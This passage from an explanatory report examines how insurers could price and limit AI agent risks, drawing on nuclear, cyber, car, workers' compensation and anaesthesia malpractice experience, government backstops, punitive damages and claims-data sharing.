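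A limit on each policy caps what an insurer owes any one customer, but it does much less to protect the insurer when one fault hits many customers. In the example, 5,000 customers lose $100,000 each, so the insurer owes $500 million even though no customer comes near a $50 million limit. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says the loss that insurers cannot afford is a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

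Insurers therefore also exclude losses that originate in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, because no deployer can control a provider's mistakes. But these exclusions are hard to apply. If a shop's agent misstates a warranty, the model may have invented the answer, or the developer may have given it an outdated document. To find out, an adjuster would have to send the same request to the model without the developer's additions, then check the instructions, the training data the developer added, and the documents the agent looked up. That requires detailed logs and the original model, which the provider may have retired before the claim arrived. A model can also answer the same question differently each time.

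Few claims are large enough to justify this work, so insurers would mostly apply the exclusion when many similar claims arrived together, and those claims contain the most information about a shared fault. If the insurer in the example excluded model faults and one struck in the seventh year, its records could show about $10 million of paid claims in each of the ten years. Its customers would have lost $500 million, but anyone judging safety by paid claims would see an ordinary year.

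Even when insurers pay for a shared loss, it can be hard to see in claims data. Many policies contain an aggregation clause, which treats related losses as one when applying limits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues want AI policies to state what links losses, for example whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss. If an insurer's database counts losses the way the policy does, a fault that harms one customer thousands of times could appear as thousands of claims or as one.

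### Scenario models

Insurers cannot learn from claims about a fault that has not happened yet, so they use scenarios. A modeller chooses an event, such as a provider releasing a faulty update, and estimates how many policyholders use the provider's model, how many of those would have a loss, and how much each would lose. The example's $500 million is the result of a small scenario of this kind. The modeller then estimates how often the event will occur. Insurers use the results to decide how much capital to hold, which is often enough to cover a loss they expect to be exceeded only once in 100 or 250 years.

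The estimated frequency of the shared fault affects the price as much as the size of the loss does. If the fault had a 2% chance of occurring each year instead of 1%, the expected cost would rise from $14.9 million to $19.8 million, and ten years without it would still be likely. Trout and colleagues' pricing formula includes an accumulation term for this, but someone has to choose its value. In the example, the multiplier would have to be 1.49 just to cover expected claims, before any cost of capital.

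Scenarios also cover only events that someone has thought of. Trout argues that insurers usually price dangers they recognise fairly well, even with little data, but fail badly at those they have not considered. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold relative to the amount insured. Trout also blames the pandemic for cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, because criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. But ransomware already dominated cyber claims in 2019, so the pandemic was probably not the only cause.

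Insurers recognise the danger of a shared model fault, which should make it easier to price. Harmful interactions between agents are harder to price because insurers know of the general danger but cannot yet describe the events they should model.

### What did nuclear insurers get right?

Nuclear power is the best example of insurers pricing a rare disaster without a claims history. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, inferred from premiums that insurers estimated one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, according to Trout. The government's estimate was one in 20,000.

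Insurers had too few accidents to calculate the figure from claims, but they had an advantage in engineering knowledge. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that many insurers created to share the risk, inspects each site and adds surcharges based on what it finds. Its ratings agree fairly well with the safety regulator's reports and with the industry's own, usually private, safety index, which suggests the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

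The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, later provided the evidence on accident rates. The NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) took real events that could have led to damage to a reactor's core, estimated the chance that each would have done so, and added up the chances for each year. For example, if 100 reactors had ten such events in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the estimated rate would be one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Trout concludes from the study that the insurers' figure had been more accurate than the government's.

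Both the estimate and the check on it therefore came from sources other than claims. AI insurers could copy the regulator's method if providers told them about model faults caught in time. For each fault, analysts could estimate the chance that it would have gone unnoticed and how many deployers it would have reached.

One reason not to expect AI insurers to do as well is that premiums cover more than expected losses, so they are an unreliable guide to an insurer's estimate of the risk. An outsider who assumed that the $5,400 premium in the example covered only claims would put the yearly chance of the shared fault at about 9%, when it is 1%. Nuclear premiums probably included a markup too, so the insurers may have thought accidents were rarer than one in 400.

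More importantly, nuclear insurers were solving a different problem. They estimated how often one plant would have a serious accident, and their policies capped what they would pay. CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and that an accident at one produces a single local loss. One faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies, which use it in different ways and have no common regulator. Inspecting each company would reveal little about the fault, so an insurer would have to inspect the model provider, which may not be its customer.

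### Who could pay for the largest losses?

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. For larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, they suggest several sources of funding.

One option is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The companies that build the most advanced models would insure one another, as nuclear power companies do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to demand care from one another and to fund safety research that no single company would pay for. Trout does not expect such a mutual to form by itself, so he proposes that governments require developers to insure against a narrow set of catastrophes. He would have them reject captives, which are insurers that a company sets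 up to cover only itself, because the loss would stay inside the same corporate group. Trout works for an AI insurer, which could benefit from compulsory insurance, though the insurer did not fund the research.

The main weakness of a mutual would be its small membership. American reactor operators jointly promise about $13 billion of cover, or roughly $130 million per reactor. If five AI developers promised the same total, each would owe $2.6 billion. That might be affordable, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. But a disaster serious enough to trigger the mutual could also frighten investors and customers away from all five companies just when they had to pay.

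Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors who buy the bonds receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. A trust holds the money from the start, so the insurer does not have to worry that investors will refuse to pay. Some researchers also hope that the bonds' prices would indicate how likely investors think a disaster is. Prices can change within a day, much faster than claims can arrive.

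However, investors demand a high return for tying up the full amount, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Their prices would have the same problem as nuclear premiums, because they combine the chance of a disaster with a reward for bearing the risk. Trout and colleagues add that AI developers know far more about their models than investors do, so a bond price might reveal little beyond what outsiders already believe.

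### Government backstops

Governments can promise to pay for losses above a certain level. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes this for AI risks that private insurers cannot cover at all. The usual model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, reactor operators collectively cover about $13 billion above that, and the government backs the rest. Without this arrangement, private insurers would not have offered enough cover for utilities to build reactors.

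One reason for a government backstop is the disruption that can follow when insurers withdraw. After September 2001, insurers quickly withdrew terrorism cover. Lenders required that cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines were grounded until governments stepped in. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues from nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably compensate victims once claims exceed what private insurers can pay. If the government will end up paying anyway, it may as well agree the terms in advance, charge for the cover and require safety measures in return. The American government has earned a modest net income from the Price-Anderson Act, its nuclear liability law.

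Critics object that a backstop can protect companies better than it protects victims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that Price-Anderson caps the industry's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it. Reitze and Rowe (1987) called nuclear liability cover an illusion and wanted utilities to set up their own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough. Backstops can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of this in the American terrorism programme, which they regard as a pure subsidy. They prefer the nuclear design because the industry loses a lot of its own money before the government pays anything.

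The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. The drug company Merck spent years in court over whether its policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack before insurers settled the $1.4 billion dispute in January 2024. A model fault would be harder to define than an attack, since its losses might build up over months. But officials would need figures from many insurers to declare that losses had passed a threshold, so a backstop might produce the industry-wide record that exclusions currently prevent.

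Abraham and Sharkey, the law professors who think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, would presumably see little need for a backstop. CSIS answers that if they are right, a backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. The government would indeed pay nothing, but if the promise leads developers to take more risks, it creates extra danger every year, including years without a catastrophe. Charging developers for the promise, at a price that depends on how safe they are, would reduce this problem, but the government would need a good estimate of the risk to set the price.

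### Making companies pay before the disaster

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that ordinary liability gives AI developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can lose no more than its assets and its insurance. If an AI system killed a million people, Weil wrote in Noema, compensation would bankrupt the company, and a worse disaster would cost it nothing more.

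Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages. A court would add these to compensation when a system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for and that came close to being a catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making AI companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

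In simplified form, the calculation is:

punitive damages = expected catastrophic harm ÷ probability of a smaller, related harm

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the company could pay almost none of that sum. The expected harm is $100 million. If the system also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind, the court would add $10 billion to the compensation for that accident. The company then faces a 1% chance of paying an extra $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk.

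The method fails if catastrophes rarely give warning. If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which nobody could pay. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for instance by training a model to avoid the minor misconduct that leads to lawsuits. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also tends to prevent the larger one. That would improve the incentive but make the court's job harder, because the judge or jury would have to estimate how the two risks are connected.

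The award is also only as accurate as the estimated chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the damages in the example are either $10 billion or $1 billion, and no claims record could show which expert is right. Trout and colleagues note that some scholars would limit or ban punitive damages to make AI easier to insure, whereas Weil would expand them. Weil would also make companies strictly liable and require them to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If insurers had to cover punitive damages, they would have to price the same unknown probability that the court had to guess. If insurers excluded punitive damages, a company without $10 billion of its own would again have little to lose.

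## Do insurance premiums make policyholders safer?

Insurers can charge a company for being dangerous before anyone is hurt, whereas courts can award punitive damages only after an accident. Premiums could therefore give firms that use AI agents a reason to prevent harm, but insurance also creates moral hazard, which can make those firms less careful. Drivers have fewer accidents when they know their insurer is watching, and nuclear insurers reward safe plants. But cyber insurance, the closest comparison for AI agents, has done less for security than its supporters hoped.

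### How the terms of cover change a firm's choices

Take the delivery firm with 20 vans, which expects 1.2 claims a year at $5,000 each, or $6,000 in total. Suppose reversing cameras would cost it $2,000 a year and halve its claims. An uninsured firm would save $3,000 and buy the cameras. An insured firm's decision depends on its policy:

| Terms of cover | What the firm saves each year by halving its claims | Does it buy the cameras? |
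|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $3,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Full cover, with experience rating on five years of claims | About $220 | No |
| The firm pays the first $2,500 of each claim | $1,500 | No |
| The firm pays the first $4,000 of each claim | $2,400 | Yes |
| The insurer checks for cameras and takes $3,000 off the premium | $3,000 | Yes |

Experience rating barely helps because the firm is small. The classical credibility rule gives its five-year record of about six claims a weight of about 0.07, so only about 7% of the improvement reaches the premium. A high deductible works, but it leaves the firm with most of the losses it wanted to insure. The discount for cameras restores the whole incentive if the insurer knows cameras work and checks that the vans have them.

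Insurers also give advice. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfill sites, and product liability insurers review designs and warning labels. An insurer can make precautions a condition of cover, and if a firm lied about them on its application, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Enforcing precautions this way is cheaper than inspecting every policyholder, because the insurer only has to check the firms that claim.

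Refusing to insure is the strongest tool where a business cannot operate without insurance. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports admit only tankers with liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off access to that insurance in 2012, shipowners stopped carrying Iranian crude and the country's exports fell sharply.

### Do insurers regulate, or only limit the damage?

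The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of their 2012 article, that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers have claims data, they lose money when they misjudge a risk, and after collecting a premium, they save money on every accident they prevent. They can also offer a discount for a precaution instead of requiring it. If the cameras would save one firm $3,000 and another only $500, a discount lets each firm decide whether to buy them, whereas a rule would make both buy them.

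Insurers can also reward precautions that benefit other people. One example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. It also deters theft of other cars, so drivers buy it less often than would be best for everyone. Insurers often give a 20% discount for it because they cover many of those other cars.

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think such examples are exceptions. In their view, most of what insurers do about safety only offsets the moral hazard that insurance created. The camera discount is an example, since it brings the firm back to the choice it would have made without insurance. Trout notes that critics have also documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers, and some encouraging policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

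Trout argues that insurance can make a firm safer only if something else was already making it careless. One such cause, which Weil stresses, is that a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $200,000 in assets has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the firm expects to lose only $2,000. An insurer that covered the full $5 million would have to charge at least $50,000. If it gave discounts for precautions, the firm would have 25 times as much financial reason to take them.

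Trout expects insurers to do the most good against catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers. Insurers can do less about small product faults, because customers already punish those by buying elsewhere.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), responding to a draft report on AI policy in California, objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. A company doesn't need insurance for harms the law doesn't make it pay for, so no insurer will charge it for them.

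### Injured workers and cautious drivers

The oldest test of premiums as an incentive is workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work regardless of fault. American states require employers to buy it, and insurers have long used experience rating to price it. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this pricing has improved safety, especially in larger firms, whose premiums depend more on their own claims records.

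Reviews of the research disagree. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that injuries fall when premiums depend more on a firm's own claims. A later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no clear evidence of this effect, though it did not include all the same studies.

Ontario created a useful test in 2004, when it made every firm's premium depend much more on its own claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) studies the change using records from 21,558 firms between 1998 and 2007. It uses seven measures of health and safety because an employer can cut its costs either by preventing injuries or by limiting what each injury costs. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* reports that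 injury claims fell more in Ontario than in British Columbia, which designed its system differently, but that British Columbia's reductions lasted longer.

A fall in claims may not mean a fall in injuries. When premiums depend on claims, as they do under experience rating, an employer can save money by persuading hurt workers not to report their injuries. Manitoba has taken measures against this. According to Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*, a 2013 report for Ontario's compensation board found that employers did suppress claims, but could not determine how many. The group, which campaigns against experience rating, also argues that the system encourages employers to hand dangerous jobs to temporary agencies, which would move the injuries to another company's record.

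Experience rating may also fail to change how employers treat workers who are already ill. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?*, a Dutch study from 2025, estimated that employers adapted work for about 30% of sick temporary employees without experience rating and about 36% with it. The sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

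Car insurance provides a much cleaner test, because insurers can monitor how people drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million drivers in 22 American states between 2012 and 2016. A large insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speeding and hard braking, and could beep when the driver did something that would lower their score. Drivers got an average of 4.6% off their first premium for joining, and those who finished got an average of 7% off later premiums. Only 10% to 20% of customers completed the programme.

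The researchers compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who were never monitored. Claims were 23% lower while the device was in the car. Many drivers had it for only part of the six months, and adjusting for this raised the estimated reduction to about 30%.

Monitored drivers had about 1.4 fewer claims per 100 drivers in their first six months than comparable unmonitored drivers. More careful driving, which stopped when the monitoring device was removed, accounted for about 0.9 of those claims, or 64%. The rest of the gap arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring. An insurer that compared the two groups without accounting for this would have overstated the effect of monitoring by more than half.

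The result may not carry over to everyone, since volunteers may find it easier to change how they drive. Still, it is strong evidence that an insurer can reduce accidents by measuring behaviour directly. The insurer would have learned much less from past claims, because the average driver in the study had a liability claim only once in ten years. After monitoring ended, drivers with the best monitoring scores had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those with the worst scores had about 40% more.

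### Why surgeons and reactors pay so differently

American malpractice insurers set premiums mainly by a doctor's specialty and location, and mostly ignore the doctor's own claims. Their reasons are statistical. A surgeon with one claim in ten years has a record with a classical weight of only 0.03. The claim may also say little about the surgeon's care, since reviewers in Utah and Colorado saw no negligence behind most of the claims they examined. Ignoring the record is therefore sensible pricing, but it means a careless surgeon pays about as much as a careful one next door. The premium gives neither of them a reason to improve. (Anaesthesia is a partial exception, because insurers gave discounts for following safety practices that came out of reviews of past claims.)

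Nuclear plants have even fewer accidents than surgeons have claims, but their insurers still charge them different prices, based on ratings by engineers who inspect each plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators realised that an accident could cost them far more than their insurance would pay. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to inspect each site and accredits operators' training. Their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then fell sharply and that nuclear insurers began to keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

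Premiums probably account for only part of the improvement in nuclear plant safety. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators' first motive was their uninsured losses. The nuclear example is still useful because insurers could reward safety without waiting for accidents, though they needed engineers who understood the plants and access to every site.

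### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers are the closest parallel to insurers of AI agents because they cover software failures, face risks that change quickly and have little past data. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then give discounts to companies that used them.

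Some evidence suggests that insurance premiums have made policyholders somewhat safer. The best quarter of cyber insurers keep their loss ratios far below the market's, and some insurers take up to 25% off the premium for good security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone.

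But a low loss ratio is weak evidence that an insurer made its customers safer. The insurer could have charged more or chosen customers who were already secure. Dropping the worst fifth of companies in Gallagher Re's scans would have cut the loss ratio without any company improving its security. The car study shows how much selection can matter even when the insurer does change behaviour. An insurer could learn whether its discounts work by comparing the same companies before and after they joined, as Jin and Vasserman did with drivers.

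The login check is better evidence because insurers required something specific that a company either had or lacked. However, the check spread late. Trout and colleagues think that if underwriters had been able to require it much earlier, they could have reduced the surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's data until it pays) that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance has done little to strengthen security. Most insurers, they say, set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its defences pays the same as before. Insurers ask about security in long questionnaires, but the answers miss important details. A company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts lack it, and an attacker can get in through one of those accounts.

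Competition makes it hard for any one insurer to do more to make its policyholders safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that clients and brokers press insurers to keep checks light, and that insurers comply because they fear losing customers. An insurer that pays for safety advice may also lose the benefit to a rival. If it spends $4,000 helping a company fix a weakness that costs $3,000 a year in expected claims, it comes out ahead only if the company stays for a second year, and by then a rival can offer the company a lower price because it is safer. Cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, along with a large share of the claims, so much of the saving from better security goes to the reinsurers.

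Insurers may not learn much from their own claims either. The lawyers they hire to manage an incident sometimes keep the findings out of writing, because a plaintiff could use them in court. The insurer then pays for the loss without finding out which safeguard failed. Ransomware surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The increases may have kept insurers solvent, but a company whose security had not changed could not tell from its higher premium what to fix.

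Ransom payments may even have increased the danger. If an insurer can pay criminals $1 million or spend $3 million rebuilding a customer's systems, paying saves it $2 million but makes the next attack more attractive. Much of the cost of that attack falls on companies it doesn't insure. According to CSIS, another study by Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that insurers arguably financed the ransomware business by routinely paying ransoms. This is third-party moral hazard, in which insurance changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract. Trout and colleagues expect the same problem with criminals who misuse AI.

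Ordinary moral hazard is probably a smaller problem in cyber insurance, because insured companies still bear most of their losses. In the average breach, insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses, according to Trout and colleagues. This also limits how much premium discounts can encourage safety. If premiums reflect only the insured losses, even a perfectly accurate premium rewards a company for little more than a quarter of the losses it prevents.

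CSIS and Schwarcz and Wolff draw different lessons from this record. CSIS thinks cyber insurers failed because they could not see inside their customers' systems, and wants standards and independent checks that would let AI insurers see inside AI companies' systems. Schwarcz and Wolff think only direct regulation, such as required audits and tests, will make AI companies much safer. They make an exception for driverless cars because their crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models. Waymo's claims record supports that exception.

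### Is the premium large enough to matter?

For an AI agent, the premium may be too small to change the policyholder's behavior much. The shop whose agent handles a million refund requests a year and makes 2,000 mistakes, 20 of which become claims, paid a premium of about $13,300. If the agent costs $1 less per request than human staff, it saves the shop $1 million a year. Even if the premium doubled, the shop would have no serious reason to stop using the agent.

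The shop might still make the agent safer to lower its premium, since it would weigh the saving against the cost of the fix, not the whole value of the agent. If the shop halved the mistakes, a perfectly informed insurer would cut the premium by half, or about $6,700. If each mistake costs a customer $500, whether or not that customer claims, halving the mistakes would save customers $500,000. A $50,000 fix would then be worth making, but the shop would not make it for the premium saving alone.

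More accurate pricing would not solve this, because $13,300 is already the right price for the claims the insurer expects to pay. The insurer pays nothing for the other 1,980 mistakes. An insurer would have much more reason to reduce harm from an agent that deletes databases, because the victims usually notice and file claims.

Conditions of cover could have more influence than discounts. According to CSIS, businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. If the shop needed cover to keep an important business partner, losing that cover could cost it far more than $6,700. An insurer could then require a limit on each payment or a full log of the agent's actions, and the shop would probably comply. This would work only if other insurers made similar demands, because otherwise the shop could switch.

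Insurers that exclude AI from every policy cannot use premiums to make policyholders safer. CSIS says that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, which it calls regulating "by withdrawal". If a firm cannot get cover however careful it is, insurance gives it no reason to be careful. But if it uses the agent anyway, it bears the losses itself, so there is no moral hazard.

Few insurers seem to be checking closely how their policyholders manage AI risk yet. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked the better-run businesses, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. The Lloyd's survey also found that insurers collect little data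 on how their customers use AI, so most of the underwriters' opinions cannot rest on much evidence.

Monitoring would be the best way to make premiums follow behaviour. The car study suggests it should continue for as long as the cover does, because drivers became riskier once the device came off. A company could restrict what its agent may do in the month before an assessment, then restore the permissions afterwards. An insurer that tested the agent once a year would miss the change, but could detect it with continuous data from the model provider.

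### Who can fix a fault in the model?

The deployer usually pays the premium, but it can fix only some of the causes of harm. It can limit what the agent may spend, require a person to approve deletions, and decide which files the agent can open, but it cannot retrain the model. If a new version of the model starts to invent warranty terms, the deployer can add a filter, switch providers, or wait for the provider to fix the problem.

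Insurers often cannot pass the cost to the provider either, because providers' contracts cap their liability. CSIS notes an exception for intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to cover customers against claims. This gives the providers a financial reason to prevent copyright infringement. The contracts give them much less reason to prevent harms whose costs the caps leave to customers, such as defamation or hiring discrimination.

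Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude faults in the underlying model from coverage. These exclusions protect insurers from losses that hit many policyholders at once, but they also mean that premiums don't reflect the risk of such faults. A deployer would therefore not get a lower premium for reducing this risk by choosing a more reliable model.

Car insurers faced a similar problem, since a driver cannot redesign a car. They funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, and manufacturers changed their designs to score better. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the ratings.

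AI insurers could rate models in the same way, or charge deployers less for using a safer one. Models differ enough for this to be worthwhile. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from leading models of similar ability, the results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. But three providers dominate the market, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept contract terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers. A poor rating would hurt a provider only if its customers were willing to move to one of the other two.

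### When AI developers insure themselves

The largest AI developers have the most influence over the models, but they cannot buy enough insurance for premiums to influence their behavior. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover for new AI risks is small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims against it. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

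Both companies have also reportedly looked into insuring themselves through captives. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s for some cyber and online liability risks. A captive can hold money in reserve and buy reinsurance, but otherwise the parent company still pays for its own losses.

Self-insurance avoids moral hazard for losses that a developer can afford, and Anthropic had a strong financial reason to avoid a second settlement of that size. But no independent underwriter decides whether the company is safe enough to cover, unless a reinsurer takes on part of the risk and asks about safety. A captive insurer does not help with losses larger than the company's assets, because it pays claims from those same assets.

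Trout thinks developers would probably take too little care even with losses they could afford. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for. One advantage of the mutual he proposes is that developers who shared a single insurer could not shop around for one that asked fewer questions. But they would also have nowhere else to go if it judged the risk badly.

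## Who would have to share claims data for others to learn from it?

A mutual that insured every large AI developer would know all of its members' losses. Ordinary insurers know only their own customers' losses, which are often too few to learn from. If the risk of similar agents doubled, an insurer with 2,000 deployments of them would miss it in nearly half of quarters. Four such insurers that pooled their claims would almost always notice it, but each would have to show its losses to three competitors. American malpractice insurers agreed to open their files in the 1980s, and the result is the best evidence of what outsiders can learn from claims.

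### What anaesthetists found in the insurers' files

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were 3% of the doctors insured for malpractice in America, but their patients received 11% of the money insurers paid out, and anaesthetists' premiums rose sharply. In 1984 the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists began several safety programmes, including the Closed Claims Project, a review of insurers' files on finished claims. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), written by the project's director, describes how it worked.

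Serious anaesthetic injuries are so rare that searching hospital records would have turned up few of them, but insurers already had the cases in one place. A typical file held the patient's records, statements from the staff, expert opinions, summaries of sworn testimony and the final cost. The first files came from a group of doctor-owned insurers and from the St. Paul Fire and Marine Company, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's notice *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986). By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

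Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers' offices, read the files, and recorded on a standard form what had caused the injury and whether the care had been appropriate, so the insurers had no forms to fill in. Project staff checked every form and sent doubtful judgments to a second anaesthetist. The database names no patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, and nobody can trace an entry back to its file. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* explains that the files cover every demand for payment, whether or not the patient sued or received anything. The project therefore avoided the gaps that a count of paid claims would have.

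Among the first 900 claims, the reviewers found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. The staff had treated all 14 appropriately, yet six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. A hospital that saw one such case would probably have put it down to bad luck. The reviewers suspected that chest compressions alone did not push enough blood to these patients' brains, and advised doctors to give adrenaline early.

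The largest group of claims involved breathing problems. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) counted 522 such claims out of 1,541, and the patient died or suffered brain damage in 85% of them. Reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the injuries. The Society considered these findings when it wrote standards requiring pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and a carbon dioxide check to confirm that a breathing tube is in the windpipe. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the project's recommended practices.

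### How much of the improvement did the project cause?

Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that experts widely regard the project as a major cause of the decline. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to about 31% over the same period.

The dates make it hard to give the project all the credit. The comparison starts in the 1970s, years before anyone reviewed a file, and hospitals were already using the new monitors by the mid-1980s, before the project published its main findings. Cheney says the claims were the only substantial national evidence at the time, but does not say that the standards depended on them.

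The share of claims for death or brain damage could also have fallen without patients becoming safer. In the 1970s, these made up 56 of every 100 claims. If their number had stayed the same while other claims rose from 44 to 125, their share would still have fallen to 31%. Cheney acknowledges that this cannot be ruled out from the claims alone, but thinks the fall in premiums since the mid-1980s points to fewer severe injuries.

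Comparing types of accident gives better evidence. Claims for inadequate ventilation, which the monitors can detect, became less common. Claims for difficult intubation, where a doctor struggles to insert the breathing tube and a monitor is little help, stayed about as common. This suggests that the monitors saved lives. The project probably helped to spread them, but nobody can say how much it sped up their adoption.

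Cheney calls the project a national quality-assurance system "albeit without a denominator". The insurers knew how many anaesthetists they covered, but not how many operations those anaesthetists had worked on, so the claims could not show how dangerous anaesthesia was. The death rates above must have come from other data. The project's leaders helped fill this gap for children by setting up a registry in 1994. From 1994 to 1997, its 63 institutions reported nearly 300 cardiac arrests in more than a million anaesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000.

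The files were also old. According to APSF (2001), anaesthesia claims close six months to more than ten years after the injury, with an average of about five years. Guidelines on difficult intubation came out in 1993, and six years later Cheney still had too few claims to judge whether they had worked. Developers replace AI agents about every eight months, or about seven times in five years. A similar review of agent claims could uncover failures that nobody had thought of, but most of the agents in its files would no longer be in use.

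### Car insurers publish, cyber insurers share among themselves

The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of the IIHS, collects claims from most large American car insurers along with the number of cars they insure, so it can calculate claim rates. It publishes claim frequency, average cost per claim and overall losses for each make and model, scaled so that 100 is the average for all cars. Car buyers and manufacturers can look up the figures.

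The institute can do this because every car has a vehicle identification number that shows its make, model and year, so the insurer doesn't have to rely on the driver for this information. AI agents have no equivalent, and a deployer may not know which version of a model its agent was using on a given day. A car model's record also partly reflects who buys it, since sports cars attract fast drivers. Likewise, an agent that banks use for payments would look worse in claims data than one that schedules meetings, even if both were equally reliable.

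Cyber insurers took much longer to cooperate. Several large ones formed CyberAcuView in 2021, more than twenty years after the first cyber policies. It analyses their combined data for its members. This helps them set prices, but a company choosing between two security products cannot look up which one has fewer claims.

### Why insurers keep their losses to themselves

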